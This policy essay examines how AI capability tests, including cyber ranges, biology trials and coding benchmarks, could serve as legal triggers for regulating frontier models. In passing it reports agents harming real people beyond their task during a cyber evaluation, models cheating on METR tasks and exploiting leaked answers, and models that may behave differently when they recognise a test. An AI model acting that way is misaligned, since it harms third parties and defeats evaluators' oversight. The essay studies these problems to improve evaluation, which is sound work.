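In cyber security, a model can carry out the whole stand-in task itself, so testers need no volunteers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task, in which the model gets standard hacking tools and must steal data from a protected internal database. The task has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

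Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, which is closer to critical infrastructure.

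With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. That imprecision matters less than in the novice trial, because an attacker can try again. If the statutory test is whether a model *can* take over such a network, one genuine success is enough. But The Last Ones had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

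AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, which puts its success rate on this network above 78% with 95% confidence.

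The test conditions again limit what can be concluded from the result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, automatic protection was running but no security team was responding, and a badly configured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

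Zero Energy would thus support a finding that the model can take control of a fairly well-secured company network unaided, if it starts inside the network and nobody intervenes. Under a statute like SB 1047, the regulator would still need other evidence to connect that ability to $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure does provide a baseline, since someone using that model under the same conditions would have failed.

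According to Epoch AI, sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence about harm, but it does not refute a finding that the model has hazardous capabilities.

The tests can also cause harm. During one AISI cyber evaluation, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI resumed most of its testing only after restricting internet access and starting to monitor runs live. A regulator who requires such tests should also require similar safeguards.

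### How companies declare a threshold reached

Developers already make these judgements under their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk it tracks. In the 2025 version, a model is High in cyber security if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

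OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cyber security and High in biology and chemistry. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The article also reports that in tests by the firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

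OpenAI therefore applied its highest level on mixed evidence. A company can err on the side of caution whenever it likes because it is applying its own rule to its own product, but a regulator would have to explain why these results were enough when the model had failed to breach the hardest targets.

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. A trial like Hong's can help show whether a model reaches CB-1, because its participants reproduced known work. It could not show whether a model reaches CB-2, because the main obstacle to developing novel weapons is original research.

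Tests of original research are still at an early stage. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two that OpenAI calls exploratory. The first uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics and has the model predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. In the second, the model develops new methods for computational biology, and testers grade their accuracy and novelty separately. Neither is close to being a legal test for novel weapons, and 21 results are very few to base a threshold on.

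The release schedule also limits what anyone can test. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after giving SecureBio access. An eight-week laboratory trial would not have fitted into those 22 days, so a statute requiring one for every model would delay releases by months.

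### Finding a capability and failing to rule it out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them, although it had not concluded that it had. In a statute, this distinction determines whether a model is designated when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is in biology. It may matter little to a company that applies the same safeguards either way. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the new models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is not confident that they don't. A regulator with the same opinion would designate the models if the rule covered any model whose dangerous capabilities can't be ruled out, but not if the rule required a finding that the model has them.

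Hong's trial makes the point in numbers. Suppose that a statute covers any model that multiplies novices' success rate by a stated factor. Under a finding rule, the regulator must prove that the increase is at least that large, so the whole confidence interval has to lie above the factor. Under a ruling-out rule, the developer must prove that the increase is smaller, so the whole interval has to lie below it. With the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, the results are:

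| Increase that triggers duties | Finding rule | Ruling-out rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Not covered | Covered |
| 2 times | Not covered | Covered |
| 3 times | Not covered | Not covered |

The rules also give developers different incentives. A developer benefits from a small trial that could hardly detect anything under a finding rule, but needs a precise one under a ruling-out rule. Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed with or without the model. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as Hong had.

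Ruling out a dangerous capability is cheaper for cyber attacks. Ten failed runs in a row exclude, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 26%, and excluding rates above 1% takes 299. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so 299 runs at those prices would cost between about $50,000 and $130,000. Even then, the developer would have excluded success only with the tools and budget it had tried. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Such a lower bound is enough for a regulator to find that a model has a capability, but a developer needs an upper bound to rule one out.

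A rule that covers any model unless its developer can rule out a hazardous capability would, taken literally, cover every strong model, because nobody can prove that a capability is completely absent. SB 1047's first version asked developers only to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. A statute could be more exact by specifying the tests, the number of runs or participants, and the upper limit that together count as ruling a capability out.

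Different duties could also require different evidence. Failure to rule out a capability is reason enough to require more testing and protection against theft, because imposing these duties by mistake costs the developer money but does not keep the model off the market. A ban on release should normally require evidence that the model has the capability. However, a developer who wants to let anyone download the model should have to rule out the capability first, because nobody can recall the copies if later tests find it.

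### A cheap screen before costly tests

No authority can afford to run a laboratory trial on every general-purpose model. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's outside studies, therefore proposes a dual trigger for the AI Act. The trigger would combine a model's general capability with its results on safety benchmarks, which measure how readily it produces harmful output.

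Every general-purpose model would first undergo inexpensive general tests, along with brief checks for manipulation and loss of human control. A model that scored below a minimum set by a group of experts from several disciplines, and showed no warning signs, would normally need no further testing. The rest would undergo more expensive tests for particular risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. Any model intended for a high-risk field, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would also undergo these tests, whatever its general score.

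The order is sensible, but it is unclear how the two results combine. Vanschoren would classify models on "a combination" of high capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies, which suggests that a model needs both. But he also wants safety tests to identify dangerous models that are not among the strongest. If the law required both, a leading model with good safety results would no longer have duties that it has today, at least on the Commission's reading of Article 51. If either were enough, the safety tests would only add models to the class. The current Act only allows models to be added, through a Commission decision under point (b).

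Safety benchmarks also measure safeguards as much as capability. In AILuminate, one of Vanschoren's examples, testers count how often a model gives in to requests for dangerous or illegal content. A developer can improve that result by training the model to refuse, without changing what it knows. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. To determine whether a model meets a capability trigger, testers should use a version without safeguards, as AISI did on Zero Energy and SecureBio did for part of its assessment.

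### Narrow models and separate triggers

A general screen can miss a model that is dangerous in only one field. Vanschoren warns that a model below the frontier can still help with cyber attacks or weapons, but his first step would exempt many such models from further testing. The fine-tuned virology model in the SB 1047 comparison would reach the second step only if someone classed virology as a high-risk field.

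The usual approach is to set a separate trigger for each risk, with its own test and threshold. A developer would owe the duties for biological risk if its model crossed the biology threshold, however poorly the model scored on other tests. OpenAI already rates its models separately for each risk. It rates GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cyber security and High in biology, but below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High in that category. A law could also match the duties to the risk, so that a model that triggered only the cyber test would not need biological safeguards.

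Designating models by their hazardous capabilities would require a cheap screening test for each risk. Otherwise, every model would have to take every expensive test. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum mentions LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and WMDP, which includes questions on knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A regulator could also consider whether the developer trained the model mainly on biological sequences, a criterion used in Executive Order 14110.

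More triggers also mean more false alarms. If four independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, about 19% will fail at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). A list of triggers, unlike the EU's general definition, also covers only the risks its drafters thought of. To address both known and unknown risks, a legislator could keep the general definition and add specific triggers for biology and cyber attacks.

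In the EU, the biological trigger would also have to apply to models that are not general-purpose, or it would miss tools that only design proteins.

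## Why test results can mislead a regulator

Whatever a trigger covers, the regulator has to decide what a test result proves. Chance was the problem in Mistral Large's near miss and the inconclusive novice trial, and more questions or more participants would have helped. Other errors would remain however large the test was. They can wrongly keep a model out of the regulated class or wrongly put one in, and the same fault can do both to different models.

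### Models that run out of tokens

In the table of 33 models by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 came 31st, with a score of −2.658. It kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It got 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get about 25%. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, which came fifth.

A regulator who trusted the table would wrongly have left R1 out of the class because of this elicitation failure. The three-step screening would also have wrongly excluded R1, and sooner, because R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, below the 65% cut-off.

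Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview probably had a similar problem. It solved 80.5% of the programming exercises but scored only 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score 10%. A tight token limit lowers scores most for reasoning models like these two. The most capable models are reasoning models, so the scores are least accurate for the models a regulator most needs to identify.

The best remedy is to count missing answers separately from wrong ones, and to reject a run with many missing answers or with results below chance. The protocol can also prevent missing answers. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, a model may use up to 1,000,000 tokens on a problem, but once it reaches 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. Another useful check, from the Frontier Model Forum, is to compare results on similar tasks. If a model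 does well on one and badly on another, the fault may be in the test.

### The program around the model

A harness is the program that gives a model its tasks, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received very different scores with two different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

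| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard harness. A law with a threshold of 80% would have covered the model when tested with the adapter but not on the standard harness.

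Comparing scores from different harnesses can also wrongly place a model in the class. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Sol does much better with similar help. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). If Sol were the reference model and the threshold were 13.3%, another developer's model that scored 30% with its own harness would enter the class, even though Sol scores higher under comparable conditions.

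ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare all models on the same terms. OpenAI objects that its models are trained to keep their reasoning, and recommends testing with the settings its products use. Both arguments are sound, but for different questions. The AI Act compares what models can do, so a regulator should run every model, including the reference model, under the same budget, both in a common harness and with its developer's recommended settings. It should use each model's better result. A test for a hazardous capability should use the best set-up that a likely attacker could build.

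The wording of a question can also affect test results. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes in phrasing made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Testers can address this by asking each question in several ways.

### When a model cheats

The research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, at a success rate of 50%. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

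| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a law covered models with a time horizon of at least 24 hours, it would not cover Sol under METR's usual rule but would under the other two. A regulator would learn little about this discrepancy from the confidence interval, because the interval for the usual rule contains neither of the other estimates. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a few disputed attempts at long tasks can greatly change the result.

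Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating has its own bias. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could also have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A regulator could do the same only if the law let it consider evidence besides the prescribed test.

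The regulator should choose the scoring rule before the test and publish the results under both that rule and the two extreme rules. If the legal threshold falls between the two extreme results, the testers should close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. They should also check their instructions, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

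SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to real open-source software. The model gets a description of each problem and writes a fix, which must pass a set of automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its older models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the description, and others checked for features that it did not mention.

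That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%; the best published score was 80.9%. If the 50-task subset that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed is typical of the benchmark, about eight of its tasks are faulty.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test questions or answers during training. OpenAI checked models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If a law based its threshold on this benchmark, a careless developer's weaker model could be wrongly placed above a stronger model that falls below the threshold only because its developer kept the benchmark out of the training data.

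OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human checks found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The best models had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, although only 531 tasks were sound by the first count and 482 by the second. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or at least 105 by the second. Some tests rejected correct work and others accepted incomplete fixes, so moving the pass mark would not correct the errors.

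A model with internet access may also find a published answer during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports how models' scores changed when the coding-tool company Cursor closed off such sources. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 79.2% to 71.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 76.3% to 76.1%. A regulator that designated models scoring at least as high as Opus 4.6 would have wrongly included Composer on the open test and correctly left it out on the closed one. Cursor ran the study itself, but it had no commercial reason to make its own product look worse.

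A benchmark can contain errors even when its questions are kept secret. Epoch AI had kept almost all of FrontierMath private, yet in June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. If a law had set a threshold score based on the old version, a model could reach it after such a correction without having improved.

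The best remedy is an independent audit of a benchmark before it gains legal force. The audit should closely examine tasks that strong models keep failing and successes that look suspicious. The law should name the exact version of the benchmark. When the regulator corrects a task, it should rescore the reference model along with the others.

### Gains after the test

Changing two settings improved Sol's performance on the ARC games without retraining. A correct test result can therefore become outdated even if the model itself does not change. Tools, fine-tuning and more computing power during use can bring out abilities that testers did not see.

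Heim and Koessler estimate that improvements after pre-training are equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. In Ho and colleagues' formula, that adds 0.27 to 0.50 units of capability. They estimate that the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, so this is roughly six to eleven months of progress. Developers make some of these improvements before release, so a model should usually gain less than this afterwards.

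The legal effect of improvements after release depends on whether the threshold moves. Under a moving threshold like the AI Act's, an improved model may only keep pace with newer ones. A test for a hazardous capability sets a fixed threshold, which a model that was correctly left out at release can cross months later. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that testers usually examine one model at a time, but an attacker could combine two with complementary strengths.

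Testers can reduce the problem by raising the budget until the results level off. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, performance typically levels off as thinking time increases, though AISI's results for Mythos Preview had not at the budget limit. The Forum also suggests adding a buffer for better techniques and treating results as valid for a limited time. An expiry date is better, because a buffer requires the regulator to guess how large future gains will be. The law should also require a new test after a major change, such as giving the model new tools.

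### Reasons to score low

Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and warns that later models that show fewer signs of misconduct may be better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. METR thinks outsiders cannot tell which from an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A low score from a model that recognises tests is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

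Developers may also have reason to want a low score if it spares them legal duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to limit this incentive, because a poor benchmark result makes the product look weak to customers. That is plausible for general benchmarks but much less so for a test of weapons-related skills, which few customers care about.

In both cases, the likely mistake is failing to designate a capable model. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it, and would look for violations through statistical analysis and whistleblower reports. A regulator could also compare the score a developer submits with the one it advertises. Neither check would reveal every case, so a low score should not exempt a model when other evidence suggests it is capable.

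### Whether the score measures what the law names

Even an accurate score may not measure the ability the test is supposed to measure. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, and the Frontier Model Forum says that developers often do too little to check for it.

Tests can overstate how well a model does software work. METR (2025) examined code that AI agents had written for real software projects. Even when the code passed all the human-written tests, METR estimated that someone would need another 26 minutes on average to make it good enough to use, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original programmers had spent on the same work. METR calls these estimates rough and subjective. If a law covered models that can do software work without help, a regulator who relied on such tests could wrongly include a model whose work still needs a person to finish it.

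The opposite mistake occurs when a test leaves out the relevant skill. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. The gaps are small, but a law meant to find the strongest programming models could miss Claude Fable 5.1 if it set its threshold at 165 on the general index.

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's near-perfect score on its own test as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the test's games have fixed rules and goals while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

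The legal text should state which ability a score is meant to show, and the regulator needs separate evidence that the score shows it. For programming, experts could grade a sample of the finished work. For a general benchmark, the regulator could repeat the ADeLe Team's comparison of the abilities it claims to test with those its tasks require. If the evidence shows only a loose relation between score and ability, the score should lead to further testing rather than to designation.

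### How well the general remedies work

A fixed protocol makes results comparable and leaves a developer less room to choose convenient settings. But it can also repeat the same mistake across models. If it set too small a token budget, for example, reasoning models would score too low. The protocol therefore needs a trial run on several types of model, and a way for a developer or the regulator to show that it fails on a particular model.

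Hidden test sets make it harder to train on the answers, and a much higher score on public questions than on equally difficult hidden ones is a warning sign of such training. But secrecy means that fewer outsiders can find errors, and the questions may still reach the developer's servers when testers use its online service. A developer can also have direct access to a test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. A regulator should keep its hidden questions away from every developer and replace them after use.

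Confidence intervals account only for random error. They are useful when a result is close to a threshold, and they can be wide even when there is no dispute over cheating. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. But a confidence interval would not have shown that DeepSeek-R1 had run out of tokens. The regulator should therefore publish the test conditions along with the interval.

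A regulator can catch both honest and deliberate errors by retesting the model. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator's result should prevail if the regulator gets a substantially higher score with the methods the developer reported. It makes sense to limit the rule to higher scores. Once leaks and cheating are ruled out, a higher score shows that the model can do the tasks, whereas a lower one may mean only that the regulator ran the test badly.

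### What a safety margin costs

A regulator can also designate models that score slightly below the line, in case the test has underestimated them. The scoring formula for the four benchmarks shows what this costs. If each benchmark has an independent random error of 2.5 percentage points, the error in the overall score is

0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.13

Suppose that 100 models have true scores 0.1 above the line and another 100 have true scores 0.1 below it. The regulator lowers the line by a margin *m* and designates every model that scores above the lowered line. If the test errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.13, the regulator misses a share Φ(−(0.1 + *m*)/0.13) of the first group and wrongly designates a share Φ((*m* − 0.1)/0.13) of the second, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

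| Margin | Missed, out of 100 above the line | Wrongly included, out of 100 below |
|---|---|---|
| −0.13 (a model must clear the line by 0.13) | 59 | 4 |
| 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.13 | 4 | 59 |
| 0.26 | Fewer than 1 | 89 |

With a margin of 0.13, the regulator catches 18 models it would otherwise miss and wrongly includes 37 more. In this example, that margin is best if missing a model does about five times as much harm as wrongly including one. A margin of 0.26 makes sense only if a miss is about 22 times as harmful. If there were twice as many models just below the line as just above it, both ratios would double.

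In the study's table, a margin of 0.26 below GPT-4o's score would expand the class from nine models to twelve by adding Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro.

A better test reduces both kinds of mistake at once. If the error comes from the choice of questions, four times as many questions would halve it. With no margin, the regulator would then miss 6 models and wrongly include 6, instead of 22 of each. More questions cost money, but the regulator needs them only for close cases. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may choose to select too many models for further assessment rather than too few. A regulator could likewise use the margin to decide which models must take a second test, and designate them only on the combined results of both tests.

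No reasonable margin can make up for a failed test. The margin would have to be 3.65 points to include DeepSeek-R1 at its published score, and that would put 31 of the 33 models in the class.

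## Making a capability trigger predictable

A developer has to decide which duties apply to its model before any regulator repeats the tests. Critics say that a capability trigger makes this impossible, because a model's capabilities become known only after training and experts disagree about them even then. They argue that the trigger therefore fails as law, since people must be able to know their legal duties in advance. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an uncertain definition leads some companies to comply with duties they don't have and others to break the law unknowingly and get punished, while the public pays for the litigation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think it unwise to make a whole regulatory regime depend on questions that specialists have not settled.

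### How much certainty the law demands

In the EU, courts can strike down legislation that violates the general principle of legal certainty. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipowners' associations challenged a directive that required countries to punish pollution from ships caused by "serious negligence", a phrase they considered too vague. The Court of Justice agreed that rules must be clear and precise enough for people to know their rights and obligations and act accordingly. But it upheld the directive because national legal systems already used the concept of serious negligence. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a pipe cartel, the Court had accepted that a law can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to apply it.

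In the United States, a court can declare a law void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a town's rule requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The shop sued before the town had enforced the rule, and lost. The Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, because companies can study the rules beforehand and may be able to ask the authority what they mean.

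By contrast, in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court found a criminal sentencing provision too vague. The provision imposed longer sentences on people with previous convictions for crimes that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court objected because judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime, estimate its risk and decide how much risk was enough. But it said that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did.

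Neither doctrine requires a number, so the critics can start only from the weaker premise that a company must be able to find out its duties with reasonable effort before it faces a penalty. The AI Act's comparison with the "most advanced" models leaves open what to measure and how much is enough, much like the statute in *Johnson*. But a developer can test a real model instead of imagining a typical one. Fining the developer of a clear market leader would be much easier to defend than fining one whose model barely matched a group that nobody had defined.

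### What a developer knows before training ends

The Institute for Law & AI agrees with the critics that capabilities can generally be measured only after training, but points out that this still allows regulation before release. Whether measuring after training is too late therefore depends on the duty. A developer that learns then that its model is covered still has time to comply with a duty to report incidents after release, but not with a duty to protect the training run from theft.

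Developers can also roughly predict a model's capabilities before training it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling laws have let regulators do this from a model's inputs. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a developer that keeps its methods and uses ten times the compute should gain between 0.28 and 0.46 units of capability, depending on the model family. The difference between those figures equals about four months of frontier progress. That forecast is precise enough for a developer whose model will fall far from the threshold. Such forecasts become less reliable as reinforcement learning and other new methods contribute more of the gain, but a developer can also test copies of the model saved during training.

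Compute is also less certain than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include synthetic data generation, failed experiments, and work repeated after a crash. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has to repeat 15% of it. If the repeated work counts, the total rises to 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the model crosses the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method of measurement exists, but consider the details unimportant because training runs grow about fourfold each year. That is true of the industry as a whole, but the details still matter to a developer just under the threshold.

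### How much expert disagreement matters

Experts disagree most about which test to use. Once a law fixes the test, most models are easy to classify. If the line is set at GPT-4o's score, only four of the other 32 models in the table by Hobbhahn and colleagues fall within two standard errors of it. The remaining 28 are clearly above or below the line, although a faulty run put DeepSeek-R1 on the wrong side. A fixed test makes the law more predictable even if it measures capability badly, so the regulator still has to correct faulty runs.

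Disagreement about hazardous capabilities is harder to resolve. The confidence interval in the novice trial in biology was so wide that specialists could accept every result and still disagree about whether the models were dangerous. A statute can settle that disagreement only by stating who must prove what.

So the objection is convincing against a capability trigger that imposes duties during training, or that punishes a developer under a test nobody has specified, but it does not defeat capability triggers in general.

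### When an imprecise test is worth its cost

Legal theorists call a precise test a rule and an open-ended one a standard. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver compared three ways to keep unsafe pilots from flying commercial aircraft. The law could ban everyone over 60, which is easy to apply but grounds healthy pilots and lets unfit younger ones fly. It could ban anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, which fits the law's purpose but leaves pilots guessing. Or it could use a long medical formula, which fits that purpose better than an age limit but is hard to follow. A compute threshold is like the age limit, "high-impact capabilities" is like the unreasonable-risk test, and a weighted benchmark score is like the medical formula.

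Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains the choice in terms of cost. An authority that writes a rule works out the answer once, in advance. Under a standard, each company and each judge has to work it out again. A rule is therefore worth writing if enough similar cases arise before it becomes outdated, or roughly if

*n* × *T* × *s* > *W*

where *n* is the number of cases a year, *T* the number of years the rule lasts, *s* the saving per case and *W* the cost of writing it. Suppose an official benchmark protocol costs €2 million and saves €100,000 in testing and legal advice per model. If it lasts six months, the update interval that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, it pays for itself only with more than 40 models a year. If it lasts two years, more than 10 a year are enough. These costs are invented, but they show why rapid progress favours standards. With tens of models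 expected above the EU's compute threshold, a protocol for general capability is probably worth its cost. Far fewer models will need an eight-week laboratory trial, and for those a standard with individual decisions makes more sense.

The calculation leaves out the harm an outdated rule can do. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of American export controls on supercomputers, which set a limit in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

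A legislature can put the standard in the statute and let a regulator write and update the detailed rule. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a dynamic definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks each law addresses. The AI Act also has this structure, but the Commission has not yet supplied the official benchmarks.

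### Ways to give developers an answer

An **official test protocol** would remove most of the uncertainty. It would specify the benchmark versions, the settings, the treatment of cheating, the reference model and the pass mark, so a developer could run the regulator's test itself. But a protocol can become outdated while officials are revising it. American agencies usually have to publish a draft and answer comments, which takes from several months to several years, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Congress would have to shorten that procedure to allow updates every six months.

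Congress should also tell the agency explicitly to define the term. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued because they did not consider motors above 1 horsepower small. The department won because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so an agency that defined "most advanced model" without clear authority would now be more likely to lose a lawsuit like this one.

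A **safe harbour** is a rule that protects anyone who meets a stated condition, even if the general test is vague. A law could provide that a model scoring below a published limit has no extra duties until the regulator says otherwise. The EU's compute presumption doesn't give this protection, because a model below 10²⁵ FLOP can still have high-impact capabilities. A safe harbour based on general scores would also exempt a specialised model that is dangerous in one field, so it should apply only to the general trigger. The limit should be somewhat below the legal threshold, because the regulator would be bound by the safe harbour even when a test error put a model under the limit. Developers of models between the limit and the threshold would still have to ask the regulator whether the duties apply.

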